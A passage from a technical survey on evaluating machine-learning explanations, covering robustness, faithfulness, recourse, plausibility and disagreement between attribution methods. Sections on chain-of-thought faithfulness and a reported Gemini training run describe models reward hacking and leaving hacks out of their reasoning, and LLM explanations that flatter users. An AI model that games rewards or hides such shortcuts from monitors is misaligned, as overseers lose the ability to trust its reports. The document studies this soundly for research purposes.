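Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tolerate unstable explanations in debugging, which suits some work on such a tree but not all of it. A programmer who checks whether the tree applies its cut-off correctly needs the explanation to change at 3. A developer who wants a better tree needs to know whether the cut-off reflects a real pattern (Hancox-Li's term) among patients. If the cut-off moved to 2.8 or disappeared when the developer refitted the tree to new data, it would probably be an accident of the sample. Smoothing the explanation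 of the original tree would hide the cut-off without showing whether it reflects a real pattern.

### What a robust model guarantees

If some instability comes from the model, a more stable model should have more stable explanations. Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that a model's robustness determines the robustness of its explanations. They call robust explanations "free" when the model is already robust.

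*Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) gives a comparable limit for SHAP. Suppose the model's output changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two inputs. With the usual straight-line distance and d features, the result is:

‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖ ≤ 2√d · L · ‖x − x′‖

Each Shapley value averages differences between two outputs. Each output can change by at most L per unit of change in the input, so their difference can change by at most 2L. Measuring the change in all d Shapley values as a single distance multiplies this limit by √d. With 100 features, the limit for the explanation is therefore 20 times the limit for the output. This limit applies to exact Shapley values, and the sampling that most software relies on can add further instability.

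The limit cannot be applied to the decision tree, because its output can jump at a cut-off and so no finite L exists. Even where a finite L exists, the gradient can change abruptly. The function f(x) = |x|, the distance of x from zero, never changes by more than 1 per unit of x, but its gradient jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. For gradients to be steady, the model's slope must change slowly as well as its output.

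Yeh and colleagues found that adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand small harmful changes to its inputs, made gradient explanations both less sensitive and more faithful. But adversarial training produces a different network, so a lender that has already refused someone cannot use it to explain that refusal.

### Smoothing an explanation

When researchers can't change the model, they can smooth the explanation. SmoothGrad, the best-known method, makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each and averages the gradients.

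For f(x) = |x| at x = 0.01, the plain gradient is 1. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1. About 54% of the noisy copies then land to the right of zero, where the slope is 1, and 46% to the left, where it is −1, so the smoothed gradient is about 0.08. At x = −0.01, the plain gradient is −1 and the smoothed gradient is about −0.08. From one input to the other, the plain gradient changes by 2 and the smoothed gradient by only about 0.16.

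*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that if a model's gradients are bounded, there is a limit on how fast explanations from SmoothGrad and C-LIME, a variant of LIME for continuous features, can change as the input changes. The limit is tighter with more noise and looser with steeper gradients, and it doesn't depend on the number of features.

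Whether 0.08 is a worse explanation than 1 depends on what someone uses it for. If x rises from 0.01 to 0.011, the output rises by 0.001. The plain gradient predicts this exactly, while the smoothed gradient predicts less than a tenth of it. If x falls by 0.1, to −0.09, the output rises by 0.08. The plain gradient predicts a fall of 0.1 and the smoothed gradient a fall of 0.008. Both predict the wrong direction, but the smoothed gradient is much closer.

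Infidelity quantifies the comparison as the average squared error of such predictions. In this table, the changes to x follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero.

| Standard deviation of the changes to x | Infidelity of the plain gradient (1) | Infidelity of the smoothed gradient (0.08) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.00000085 |
| 0.1 | 0.0170 | 0.0085 |

For the larger changes, smoothing halves the infidelity to 0.08, and no other single number would give a lower value. More generally, for any reasonably well-behaved function, the smoothed gradient has the lowest possible infidelity if the changes in the test have the same Gaussian distribution as the noise in SmoothGrad. For much smaller changes, the plain gradient has lower infidelity than the smoothed one.

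### Does smoothing cost faithfulness?

Tan and Tian argue that an explanation method may become less faithful as it becomes more robust. They prove that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad and report that experiments with six explanation methods and four kinds of network support their theory. *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* had identified a similar trade-off between the accuracy and robustness of saliency maps.

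Yeh and colleagues found that smoothing could improve both properties at once. These are some of their results, with lower numbers better in every column:

| Images and method | Maximum sensitivity, plain | Maximum sensitivity, smoothed | Infidelity, plain | Infidelity, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, gradient | 0.86 | 0.23 | 4.12 | 1.84 |
| Handwritten digits, Integrated Gradients | 0.77 | 0.22 | 2.75 | 1.52 |
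| Small colour photographs, gradient × input | 1.15 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 13.94 |
| Large photographs, gradient × input | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The gains are large for digits. For photographs they are uneven, and in one row the sensitivity doesn't improve at all.

The table for |x| suggests why both sides can be right. Yeh and colleagues tested large changes to images, replacing a digit with a noisy blank image or removing whole squares from a picture. An explanation averaged over a neighbourhood has an advantage in predicting their effects. In a test that uses tiny changes, or that takes the plain gradient as the correct answer, the same averaging counts as an error. Ye (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, reports that more smoothing reduces fidelity to the plain gradient. The stability Ye studies is also different. It is how little an explanation changes when the network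 is trained on a different random sample of data.

Yeh and colleagues prove that the infidelity of a smoothed explanation is at most a certain factor times the average infidelity of the original explanations nearby. This does not guarantee that smoothing helps, because the factor can exceed 1. The factor tends to be below 1 when the model's responses vary much less across the neighbourhood than the explanation's predictions do, and when the errors at neighbouring inputs have opposite signs and cancel out. Neither condition is likely to hold if the neighbourhood is too wide. When the researchers increased the smoothing, infidelity fell and then rose.

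They also show that an explanation much more sensitive than the model must have high infidelity somewhere nearby. For example, lowering x by 0.1 raises |x| by 0.08 if x starts at 0.01, and by 0.1 if x starts at −0.01. These changes are similar, but the plain gradients at the two points predict changes in opposite directions, so at least one prediction must be badly wrong. Excess instability is therefore evidence of unfaithfulness, as long as faithfulness is tested with changes of that size. With changes of 0.001, the plain gradients would be right at both points.

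Averaging gradients over noisy copies of an input gives exactly the gradient of a blurred model, whose output is the original model's output averaged over the same noise. For |x|, the blurred model has a rounded bottom in place of the sharp corner at zero. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, treat a smoothed explanation as an explanation of this surrogate model, and measure the resulting "explanation gap". For image networks, they attribute the grainy look of plain gradient maps to the network itself, which sometimes relies on individual pixels. If they are right, smoothing hides this reliance, and a developer worried about it would want the grainy map.

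*Is your explanation stable?* (2022) also found that the result depended on the test. Its smoothing procedure slightly lowered the faithfulness of some methods on traditional metrics but significantly raised it on metrics designed to be robust. The paper suggests that the unsmoothed explanations scored higher on traditional metrics because they picked out fragile features or artefacts. That criticism is fair if the network doesn't use those features, but a faithful explanation should include any that it does use. Subhash and colleagues conclude from the mixed results that robustness and faithfulness need not conflict, and *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) holds that the right balance between them depends on the task.

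Lower infidelity from smoothing may also make little difference to the people who read the explanation. Yeh and colleagues trained two networks on captioned pictures of birds and frogs, one relying only on the picture and the other only on the caption. They showed explanations to 16 people, who had to work out whether a network was using the picture or the caption. Smoothing lowered the infidelity of gradient maps from 0.55 to 0.38, but people's accuracy rose only from 47% to 50%, which is what guessing would achieve. Accuracy was 88% with an explanation designed to predict the effect of removing the picture or the caption, though this explanation was built for the exact question in the study.

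### Advice that cannot change gradually

The conflict is sharper for recourse, which is advice to a person on how to obtain a better decision. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, call an attribution method recourse sensitive if its attributions always point in a direction that would help the user enough, whenever such a direction exists within reach. This requirement is lenient, because any such direction will do and the size of the attributions doesn't matter. They call a method robust if its explanation changes continuously with the input. They prove that, under mild conditions, for any way of measuring what users want from the output, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method can be both recourse sensitive and robust.

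In their simplest example, f(x) = x², a user wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can change x by at most 2.

- Moving right is enough if (x + 2)² − x² ≥ 1, which means x ≥ −0.75.
- Moving left is enough if (x − 2)² − x² ≥ 1, which means x ≤ 0.75.

Users below −0.75 have to move left and so need a negative attribution, while users above 0.75 have to move right and need a positive one. A continuous attribution must therefore be zero somewhere in between. A zero means that no direction helps, but every user in between can succeed by moving either way. SmoothGrad gives 2x for this model, whatever the amount of noise, so it fails the user at x = 0. A method whose attribution jumps from negative to positive at x = 0 would give every user advice that works, even though users at −0.01 and 0.01 would get opposite advice.

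Fokkema and colleagues also give an example based on van Erven's attempt to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card. Their hypothetical photo checker squares the difference in average brightness between the person and the background, and rejects pictures with too little contrast. If the two are equally bright, the applicant could fix the picture by darkening the background. For such a picture, Gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients give every pixel zero, and SHAP gives every pixel the same tiny negative value. LIME's result depends on the choice of patches, but with one patch for the person and one for the background, it gives every pixel a large positive value. None of these maps helps the applicant, because lightening or darkening the whole picture would not change the contrast.

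Counterfactual explanations always provide recourse when it is within reach, so for some models they must change abruptly between nearby inputs. Suppose a model with two features rejects every input inside a circle. The shortest ways out from two points just to the left and right of the centre lead in opposite directions. Inputs with more than one shortest way out, such as the centre itself, are rare, but Fokkema and colleagues warn against dismissing the problem for that reason, because everyone near such an input has a close neighbour who receives very different advice.

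The theorem still allows robust recourse for some models. If users want to reach an accepted class and the accepted inputs form a convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), each rejected user has a single nearest accepted input, which shifts gradually as the user's own input shifts. Linear scoring rules meet this condition, but adding one squared feature can break it, and decision trees and neural networks can also fail to meet it.

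Where the two properties conflict, Fokkema and colleagues put recourse first because it is the purpose of the explanation. They also suggest changing the task. An explanation could use a more abstract feature, such as contrast instead of individual pixels, or it could list every direction that works. The lists for x = −0.01 and x = 0.01 would both contain "left" and "right", so the neighbours would receive the same explanation. The made-up lender could likewise tell its first applicant about both routes to approval, the higher income and the longer residence.

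People who act on such advice also need it to stay valid. Mishra and colleagues point out that by the time an applicant has raised their income by the recommended amount, their other features may have changed, or the lender may have retrained its model. Some methods search for counterfactuals that would still succeed after moderate changes to the model. They usually recommend a somewhat larger change than the minimum, so the applicant has to do more, but the advice is less likely to become outdated.

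## Plausibility: whether an explanation should match what people expect

Most researchers use "plausibility" to mean agreement with human judgement, so an explanation can be faithful and robust but still implausible. Many who study counterfactual explanations instead use the word to mean closeness to realistic data. A counterfactual that gives a 20-year-old loan applicant 30 years at one address is implausible in this second sense, even if a loan officer agrees that long residence helps an application.

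### Agreement with human judgement

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes two common ways to measure plausibility. In the first, people mark the evidence in advance, and researchers compare those marks with the explanation. For example, if an annotator marks four words in a hostile film review and the explanation highlights five, and three words are on both lists, then there are six different words in all and the overlap is 3/6, or 50%. In the second, researchers show people the explanation and ask how convincing it is.

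Both scores depend on whom the researchers ask. *From Plausible to Actionable* gives the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which might convince a layperson but not a doctor who notices the flawed reasoning. The paper also objects to comparing explanations with a single human answer. People who label hate speech, for instance, often disagree about a post or give different reasons for the same label, so an explanation can match one person's reasons but not another's.

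Sun separates plausibility from utility, which is whether an explanation helps people reach a goal such as deciding when to rely on a model. An explanation can have either quality without the other. For example, when LIME traced a prediction of atheism to the word "Posting", its explanation was implausible but useful for deciding whether to rely on the model.

### Closeness to realistic data

Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, define a plausible counterfactual as one that could have come from the real cases with the desired outcome:

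x′ ~ p(x | y⁺)

Here x′ is the altered input, y⁺ is the desired outcome, such as "approve", and p(x | y⁺) is the true distribution of cases with that outcome. A common way to find such counterfactuals is to train a second model on the data and search only among inputs it can generate. The explanation then depends on both models, although it is supposed to explain only the first.

Altmeyer and colleagues show the problem with a network that recognised handwritten digits with more than 90% accuracy. They used three methods to alter a picture of a nine until the network classified it as a seven. The method of Wachter and colleagues, which looks for the smallest change, produced a picture that looked almost the same as the original. Another method, which looks for changes that make the network confident, produced a picture that resembled an adversarial example, an input altered to fool a network.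 The third, REVISE, used a second model and produced a much more convincing seven.

The network gave all three pictures a high probability of being a seven, so all three accurately reflected its output. But a developer who saw only the convincing seven might conclude that the network recognises sevens as people do. The other two pictures show that it also classifies as sevens images that no person would.

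Altmeyer and colleagues therefore define a faithful counterfactual by replacing the true distribution with the one that the model has learned:

x′ ~ p_θ(x | y⁺)

The symbol θ denotes the model's parameters. To draw samples from this distribution, the researchers start with a random input and change it in many small steps. Each step moves the input towards a higher score for the desired class and adds a little noise. They then measure implausibility, which is the counterfactual's average distance from real cases in the class, and unfaithfulness, which is its average distance from the generated samples.

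For example, suppose that people who repay their loans earn £44,000, £46,000 and £48,000. A poor model has learned only that more income is better, so the cases generated from it earn £60,000, £70,000 and £80,000. The distances, in thousands of pounds, are:

| Income in the counterfactual | Implausibility | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| £46,000 | 1.3 | 24 |
| £70,000 | 24 | 6.7 |

If the model had learned the true distribution, a faithful counterfactual would also be realistic. Altmeyer and colleagues want counterfactuals to be only as plausible as the model permits. Their method, ECCCo, favours inputs that score highly for the desired class and avoids those for which several labels remain credible. It needs no second model, and they report that it matches the best existing methods when the model's gradients are available.

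Their standard of faithfulness requires more than a true statement about the output. If the poor model approves anyone who earns over £45,000, then £46,000 would have been enough, yet that counterfactual scores badly for faithfulness. An applicant would rather hear about the £46,000, while the £70,000 is more useful to a developer, who wants to know what the model treats as a typical good borrower.

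### When a strange explanation is a warning

The main argument for plausibility assumes that a model relies on good evidence, that an expert knows what good evidence looks like, and that an explanation describes the model accurately. If all three assumptions hold, the explanation should look sensible to the expert. If it looks strange, at least one assumption is false, and somebody should find out which.

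Haufe and colleagues give an example from breast screening. A radiologist would probably trust a cancer diagnosis if the explanation pointed to tissue the radiologist also considered cancerous, but might reject the model if the explanation pointed to something known to be unrelated to cancer.

How much we can learn about a model from whether its explanation looks sensible or strange depends on the explanation method. Suppose 20% of models are flawed, and a faithful method gives sensible-looking explanations for 90% of sound models but only 20% of flawed ones. A flattering method might instead give sensible-looking explanations for 90% of both sound and flawed models.

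| Method | Chance that the model is flawed if the explanation looks sensible | Chance that the model is flawed if it looks strange |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 5% | 67% |
| Flattering | 20% | 20% |

A strange explanation from the faithful method raises the chance of a flaw from 20% to more than 60%. The chance stays at 20% with the flattering method, however the explanation looks. Plausibility therefore helps in judging a model only if nobody has chosen or trained the explanation method to produce plausible results.

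Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, argue instead from what professionals need. In their example, a system recommends changing a patient's medication. A list of SHAP values (age +0.12, blood pressure −0.08, kidney function +0.15) describes the model, but a practitioner wants to know why the change makes clinical sense. Meske and colleagues propose systems that explain recommendations in the profession's terms and, where appropriate, prioritize plausibility in context over full detail about the algorithm. They intend these systems to complement existing explanation methods.

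Their evidence comes from observing and interviewing six nursing staff in German home care and interviewing six AI experts. This evidence can show what people want from an explanation, but not whether they would make better decisions with it. A clinical reason for a dose can also be medically sound even if it played no part in the model's recommendation. It is then medical advice, which a nurse can check against medical knowledge, but the nurse may mistake it for evidence that the model based its recommendation on the right things.

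### Why expert approval is weak evidence

Like Jacovi and Goldberg, *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) objects to judging explanations by what people already know. That knowledge is independent of the model, so a faithful explanation will score unfairly low if the model works in an unexpected way.

Haufe and colleagues point out that experts can accept wrong explanations as well as reject correct ones. An expert may reject a correct explanation because the model uses a complex pattern that nobody has noticed yet. Suppressor variables make this likely even with familiar data. For example, a doctor could reasonably dismiss an explanation that gives breakfast a large role in diagnosing diabetes.

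Experts may also accept an incorrect explanation because it fits their beliefs, and the explanations they see can change those beliefs. If explanations highlight breakfast for one patient after another, a doctor may come to believe that breakfast is informative about diabetes, and will then find the next such explanation plausible. Haufe and colleagues warn that this cycle could harm scientific research.

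In the bail study described earlier, Lakkaraju and Bastani's *How do I fool you?* (2019), domain experts preferred explanations without race and sex. Their objection to race is a reasonable view about how courts should make decisions, but it makes their approval a poor test of an explanation's accuracy. Developers who ranked explanation methods by such ratings would favour whichever method was best at leaving race out.

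*Aligning Faithful Interpretations* calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue. People who ask for an explanation want to understand how a decision was made, not to be persuaded that it is correct, even when it is. A system built to persuade therefore serves a different goal from that of its users.

Some researchers would keep people out of the evaluation altogether. According to *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that this makes assessments more objective and saves time. Haufe and colleagues call human judgement important but insufficient by itself. They want researchers to establish that a method is correct for its purpose before improving how well its explanations fit human knowledge.

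### Language models that explain wrong answers

Language models now write many of the explanations that people read. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that these explanations tend to be highly plausible partly because developers train the models to be coherent and helpful, and partly because the models tend to agree with or flatter their users. An explanation that confirms what the user already believes is easy to accept.

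The paper cites two 2026 studies, by Palta and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues, in which people often found a model's explanation persuasive even though its answer was wrong. Fan and colleagues also warn that such explanations may make users worse at noticing errors. Ajwani and colleagues call this effect "adversarial helpfulness".

These results show that people cannot rely on plausibility to tell right answers from wrong ones. The explanations may still have been faithful, because an explanation can accurately describe the bad reasoning that led to a model's mistake. A reader who finds such an explanation convincing has misjudged the reasoning rather than the explanation's faithfulness.

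More elaborate reasoning may make the problem worse. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) note that models trained to reason at length give more structured and persuasive answers, which makes invented facts harder to spot.

*From Plausible to Actionable* suggests treating a model's explanation as an argument for people to evaluate. In medicine, for example, the model could present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. An argument can be worth considering regardless of how it was produced, although the paper also holds that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The proposal works best when readers can check the argument themselves, but the studies of wrong answers suggest they often fail to.

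### Training a model to give approved explanations

Developers can also build human judgement into training. In explanation-guided learning, people mark the evidence a model ought to use, and training penalises the model when its explanations highlight other evidence. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested whether this makes the model use the marked evidence, as developers hope.

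Researchers pasted pictures of clothes onto photographic backgrounds and trained networks to name the garment. In most versions of the data they added a shortcut: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background that went with the garment, or a tint over the whole picture. The shortcut matched the right answer in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training pictures. In one set of test pictures they assigned the shortcuts at random, so that a network relying on them would do badly. They also tested the networks on pictures that contained only the garment or only the shortcut.

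The outline of the garment served as the human-approved evidence. Four training methods used it in different ways, with these results for a standard image network:

| Method | What training adds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Pictures with everything except the garment blanked out | Largest gains in accuracy without the shortcut, modest gains in plausibility |
| Uncertainty | A penalty for confident answers when the garment is hidden | Accuracy rarely improved, no consistent gain in plausibility |
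| Invariance | A penalty for attributions outside the garment | Clear gains in plausibility, small and inconsistent gains in accuracy |
| Alignment | A penalty for attribution maps that differ from the outline | Clear gains in plausibility, small and inconsistent gains in accuracy |

The main measure of plausibility was the share of the total attribution that fell inside the garment. Invariance and alignment raised this share by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on pictures with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. Sufficiency raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. The researchers set the strength of each method to whatever gave the best accuracy on the pictures with random shortcuts, so the small accuracy gains from invariance and alignment are not due to settings chosen to favour plausibility.

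Invariance and alignment acted on gradient maps during training. The gains in plausibility carried over to SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which also use gradients, but were weaker and less consistent for LIME, SHAP and occlusion, which alter the picture and measure how the output changes. This pattern suggests that training changed the gradients more than it changed what the networks relied on. A network can lower the penalty by relying more on the garment, or by changing its gradients at the training pictures while its outputs stay much the same.

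Sufficiency works differently because it changes the network's input. A network cannot use a coloured square that is missing from the picture, so it has to learn something about the garment. This helped most when the shortcut was a square or a strongly matched background. The gains were smaller for a tint, which also colours the garment and so remains when the rest of the picture is blanked out.

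Faithfulness did not rise with plausibility or accuracy. The deletion test used to measure it removes pixels in order of importance, once starting with the most important and once with the least, and records how soon the network changes its answer. When the background matched the garment 95% of the time, sufficiency made the network more accurate and more reliant on the garment, but the faithfulness scores of all six explanation methods fell. Part of the drop could be because sufficiency had trained the network to handle blanked-out pixels, which the deletion test also uses. But a version of the test that added noise to the pixels instead led to similar conclusions.

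In another case, the researchers combined all four methods on pictures in which the coloured square matched the garment 95% of the time. The network became more accurate on pictures with random squares and relied more on the garment. Its explanations became much more plausible but less faithful. Dembinsky and colleagues think the explanations shifted towards the garment more than the network's reliance did. Before this training, the explanations could be very faithful because they pointed to the square the network was using.

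Dembinsky and colleagues relate their results to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it. They do not reject explanation-guided learning. In one study they cite, engineers trained a network to find crack tips in materials and required its explanations to match the physical stress field around the tip. Such a target comes from the causes of the phenomenon, and training towards it may improve the network as well as its explanations. The garment experiment was artificial, and shortcuts in medical images, for example, may be harder to separate from the real evidence.

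### What models leave out of their reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It reads like a record of how the model reached its answer. Researchers have tested whether that record is accurate by adding a hint to a question, such as a note that a professor favours answer B. If the model chooses A without the hint and B with it, the hint probably caused the change, and the chain of thought should mention it. Researchers have to repeat the question several times because a model can also change its answer by chance.

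*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models in such studies often fail to mention the planted influence. It then tests models on ordinary questions with nothing planted, asking "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?". Models sometimes answered yes to both or no to both, and gave a coherent argument each time. The paper gives preliminary evidence that these models leaned towards "yes" or "no" from the start and then argued for that answer.

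This happened at rates of up to 13% in publicly released models. Models trained to reason at length did better, with 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. These low rates are encouraging, but they measure only one kind of failure, since a model can give two consistent answers and omit the real cause from its reasoning both times. The paper also found models using subtly illogical steps to make guesses at hard mathematics problems look like rigorous proofs.

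### The Gemini training penalty

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which Google published in October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking also applied, by mistake, to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

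Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have seen a large improvement. But features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks it carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

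If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. Most hacks were still mentioned, so the 61% drop in telltale words overstates the drop in disclosure. A monitor that searched for those words would have missed more hacks than a monitor that looked for any admission.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty no longer took the model's reasoning into account. In that run, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty therefore probably caused the model's silence about hacks, although the evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any released model.

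A calculation shows why training can have this effect. Suppose a model earns one point if its code passes the tests. An honest attempt passes 40% of the time, and a shortcut always passes. The table shows the average reward under three rules.

| What the model does | No penalty | Penalty of 0.7 for mentioning a shortcut | Penalty of 0.7 for taking a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
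| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Takes a shortcut silently | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |

If developers penalize a model for mentioning shortcuts, its best policy is not to mention them, because it then keeps the whole benefit of using them. Penalizing the use of shortcuts makes honest reporting the best policy, but only if developers can detect shortcuts without relying on the model's reasoning. If they detect a shortcut only by reading the reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by leaving the shortcut out, and the last column becomes the same as the middle one.

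Training can put pressure on a model's written reasoning even if nobody sets out to penalise particular words. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute trained openly available models on programming problems where the models could learn to cheat. They found that a KL penalty could make the written reasoning unfaithful. This common penalty discourages a model from drifting away from the text it would have produced before training. One possible reason is that a model that had not yet learned to cheat would rarely write about cheating, so the penalty favours reasoning that leaves it out.

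A model with more control over its written reasoning can more easily produce the reasoning that training rewards, regardless of how it actually reaches its answer. Cheng points to a benchmark of this control on which an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores higher than all current models.

Google cites the accidental penalty as a reason for its policy of not penalising what its models write in their reasoning. The policy removes one cause of hacks going unmentioned, but the model already left about one hack in nine unmentioned when the run began.

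## Which methods count as good for which purpose

Plausibility also affects how professionals choose between explanation methods. Krishna, Han and colleagues found in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) that when two methods explain the same output differently, many practitioners trust the one that fits their intuition. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One remembered a refused loan where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal under one method and against it under another.

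Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement between six methods on four datasets. One of their measures, feature agreement, is the share of top features that two explanations have in common. A stricter measure counts only features with the same rank in both. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. For photographs, the result depended on whether the methods rated patches or single pixels. LIME and SHAP, which rated patches, had 95% of their top patches in common. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad rated pixels, and the correlation between their rankings was 0.001.

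Some of this disagreement arises because gradients estimate the effect of a small change in a feature, while Integrated Gradients estimates how much the feature contributed compared with a baseline. On records of criminal defendants, plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed closely with gradient × input, which multiplies each derivative by the feature's value. But plain gradients and SmoothGrad both disagreed strongly with Integrated Gradients.

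The made-up lender's first applicant earned £30,000, owed £20,000 and had lived at one address for a year. The gradients are 4 for years at the address, 2 for income and −1 for debt. Gradient × input gives 60 for income, −20 for debt and 4 for years at the address. Both explanations are correct, yet years at the address ranks first in size in one and last in the other. Sarpong and Commey consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting attributions is right, because the answer depends on which assumptions a person prefers. That is true of the numbers alone, but an applicant who asks what another year at the address would add is asking a definite question that only the gradient answers.

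Practitioners rarely choose in this way. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to 25 researchers and engineers. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose SHAP 67% of the time it was on offer and gradient × input 7% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, another third concerned intuition, and 23% were that LIME or SHAP suits tabular data. Of the fourteen participants who had met such disagreements at work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and only two proposed measuring something such as faithfulness.

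*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training a model so that different explanation methods agree about it. This could spare practitioners a difficult choice between conflicting explanations, but agreement is poor evidence of a real pattern when developers have trained for it.

### Setting the balance directly

Most explanation methods favour some standards over others as a side effect of how they work. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* introduces POE, a method that lets the user choose the balance. It searches for the attributions Φ that minimise a weighted sum:

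total loss = λ_F · L_F + λ_R · L_R + λ_S · L_S + λ_C · L_C

The user sets the weights λ. Each L is a loss, which is lower when the explanations have more of one property.

| Property | What its loss adds up |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness (F) | The squared distance between each explanation and the model's gradient at that input |
| Robustness (R) | The squared distance between the explanations of two inputs, with more weight for similar inputs |
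| Smoothness (S) | The squared difference between the attributions of related features in one explanation, such as neighbouring pixels |
| Simplicity (C) | The sizes of all the attributions |

Take again the two applicants who earn £34,990 and £35,010, on either side of the made-up lender's cut-off for counting debt. If the user cares only about faithfulness and robustness, the best attributions for debt are:

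| Weight on faithfulness | Weight on robustness | Debt, at £34,990 | Debt, at £35,010 | Faithfulness loss | Robustness loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.67 | −0.33 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.56 | −0.44 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

The three rows are points on a trade-off curve, where reducing either loss raises the other. The first step along the curve removes most of the robustness loss and raises the faithfulness loss only modestly. Further steps raise the faithfulness loss more and reduce the robustness loss less. At the far end, both applicants receive −0.5, which is wrong for each.

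If the weight on simplicity is twice the weight on faithfulness and the other two weights are zero, every attribution moves one point towards zero. The first applicant's attributions change from 2 for income, 4 for years at the address and −1 for debt to 1, 3 and 0. The applicant has one fewer factor to read about, but the explanation now understates the other two.

Tuning an older method does not reliably produce such a curve. SmoothGrad is supposed to exchange faithfulness for robustness as the user adds noise, but on some of the paper's test functions it did not. The reason is easy to work out for functions of one feature:

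| Function | Plain gradient | Smoothed gradient, with noise of standard deviation 1 | Effect of smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| sin x | cos x | 0.61 × cos x | Explanations move closer together |
| x³ | 3x² | 3x² + 3 | Differences between explanations stay the same |
| eˣ | eˣ | 1.65 × eˣ | Explanations move further apart |

The explanation becomes less faithful to the gradient in all three cases, but it becomes more robust only for the sine. These tests compared every pair of inputs, not only close neighbours, so they do not contradict the earlier results on small changes.

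For most functions in the paper's comparison, POE was the only method whose explanations covered the whole curve. A method that blends existing explanations was limited by the ones it had to blend, and one based on a genetic algorithm found a scattered set of good explanations but didn't let users choose a particular balance. On a photograph, users of POE could also separately control two kinds of visual noise, differences between the maps of similar pictures and differences between neighbouring pixels in one map, whereas SmoothGrad reduces only the first.

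The paper cites user studies to show why people need this control. Participants did better with faithful explanations when auditing a model for compliance, with robust ones when predicting what a model would do in a new case, and with smooth ones when looking for bias. But POE can optimise only what its formulas measure. It defines faithfulness as closeness to the gradient, so it would penalise the attribution of 60 points to income, which is the exact answer to the baseline question. None of its losses refers to the target either, so no setting of the weights will reliably separate a suppressor variable from a feature associated with the outcome.

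### Purposes and methods

The next table applies the tests and proofs from earlier sections to five purposes. It assumes that a method has enough samples to give a stable answer.

| Method | Checking a model | Changing the decision | Changing the real outcome | Finding scientific hypotheses | Justifying a decision to the person affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional Shapley values | Good: unused features get zero, though impossible inputs can distort the rest | Poor: they compare a case with a baseline, not with nearby cases | Poor: they describe entries in a program, not causes | Weak: they credit suppressors and miss causes the model dropped | Partial: they list factors the model used, but not why those should count |
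| Observational Shapley values | Partial: they reveal proxies but credit unused features | Poor: they may point to a feature the model ignores | Poor: they do not separate causes from correlations | Useful with an accurate model, though suppressors still get credit | Poor: they may name a factor the lender never used |
| LIME | Useful near one case, but developers can deceive it | Partial: it finds local effects and misses cut-offs | Poor: a local effect on the output may not affect the outcome | Weak: it credits suppressors | Weak: the reasons can change with a new random sample |
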